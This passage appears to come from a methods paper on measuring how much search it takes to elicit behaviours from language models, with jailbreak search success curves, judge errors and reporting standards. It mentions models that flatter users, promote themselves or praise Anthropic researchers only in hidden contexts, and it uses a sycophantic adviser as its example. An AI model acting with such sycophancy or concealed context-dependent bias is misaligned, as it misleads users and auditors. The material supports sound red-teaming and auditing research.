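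The remaining test is whether characters that take less searching to find also appear more often in ordinary conversations, where nobody is searching for them. This needs a large sample of such conversations and a judge to record how often each character appears.

The test is difficult for rare characters. If a character appears in one in 100,000 conversations, a researcher needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of responses would produce about 3,000 false cases in that sample and about three real ones. People would have to check every case the judge passed, or the judge would have to be far more accurate.

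None of the experiments described so far compares how much search it takes to elicit a behaviour with how often the behaviour appears in everyday use. In AuditBench, the agent used ordinary chat to reliably identify flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which the models showed in ordinary replies. It often missed behaviours that appear only in special contexts, such as unusually positive feedback for researchers at Anthropic. These results hint at the expected pattern, that more frequent behaviours take less search to find, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how often the behaviours would appear in real use.

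The relationship is probably weak unless the search is limited to fluent prompts and includes long conversations. A cost that fails this test could still be a good measure of how easily a determined person can find a prompt.

### Success curves

Even a valid measure can rank two characters in opposite orders at different search budgets. Suppose a researcher runs 20 searches for each of two characters, A and B. This table shows invented results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

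| Budget per search | Character A | Character B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 40% (19–64%) | 5% (0–25%) |
| 10,000 queries | 45% (23–68%) | 90% (68–99%) |

With 100 queries, A looks eight times as easy to reach as B, but with 10,000, B succeeds twice as often. This could happen if a few obvious prompts elicit A and almost no others do, while B needs an unusual prompt that most searches eventually find. If each success rate rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, the two rates are equal at about 750 queries.

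The researcher should plot the success curve, which shows the share of searches that reach the threshold within a given number of queries, because no single number describes these results well. The median search for B would take about 1,100 queries, but A has no median within the budget because fewer than half of its searches succeed.

If some searches stop early for another reason, such as a price limit, counting them as failures would make the character look too hard to reach. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, handles this:

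*S(b)* = 1 − Π (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ), with the product taken over every cost up to *b* at which a search succeeded

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of searches that succeeded at that cost, and *n*ᵢ is the number still running just before it. The estimator assumes that the searches that stopped early were no more or less promising than the others.

The same 20 searches can produce the whole curve, because a search that runs to 10,000 queries also shows what was found in the first 100. But a program set up for a long search may use its first 100 queries to explore, so the curve can underestimate what a program designed for 100 queries would achieve. The intervals in the table cover only random variation between seeds. A different set of questions or a different attacker could shift the whole curve.

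### What to report

A report needs enough detail for other researchers to make fair comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The comparison counted the new method as successful on a request if the best of 392 responses passed, but allowed GCG only one response.

Plain-request baselines can have the same mismatch. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of a set of plain requests 50 times, and at least one response passed for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best attack on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request, but it had tried each plain request only once.

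They also show that a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, both models have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates average 46% and 60%. A report should therefore give the judge's false passes and false failures separately for each target and search method.

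The table lists what a report should state, with an invented example for the sycophantic adviser.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target definition | The full rubric, which requires the adviser to endorse the user's decision and doesn't count praise alone |
| Success threshold | At least 80% of responses score 70 or more, with results also given for cutoffs of 50 and 90 |
| Question set | 20 questions for the search and 100 new ones for the final test, all published |
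| Target settings | Model version, system prompt and sampling temperature |
| Search method and attacker | TAP, with the attacker's name, version and full instructions |
| Limits on the prompt | At most 60 tokens, a fixed fluency limit, and no use of the word "sycophantic" |
| Length | The shortest passing prompt found, in tokens and in bits |
| Queries | Every query sent, including failed searches and retesting |
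| Compute | Total operations by the target, attacker and judge |
| Success curve | 20 seeds, with 95% intervals at each budget |
| Judge's errors | False passes and false failures, checked against human labels |
| Plain-request baseline | The same questions, threshold and number of attempts |
| Shared training cost | None for TAP; for a trained investigator, the total and the number of characters that share it |

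Researchers should also publish a log of every query, with the prompt, response, score and cumulative cost. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, and that without detailed records, other researchers usually can't correct the figures later. With a full log, another researcher can apply a different judge or threshold to the same responses and recalculate the curve, up to the point where each search stopped.
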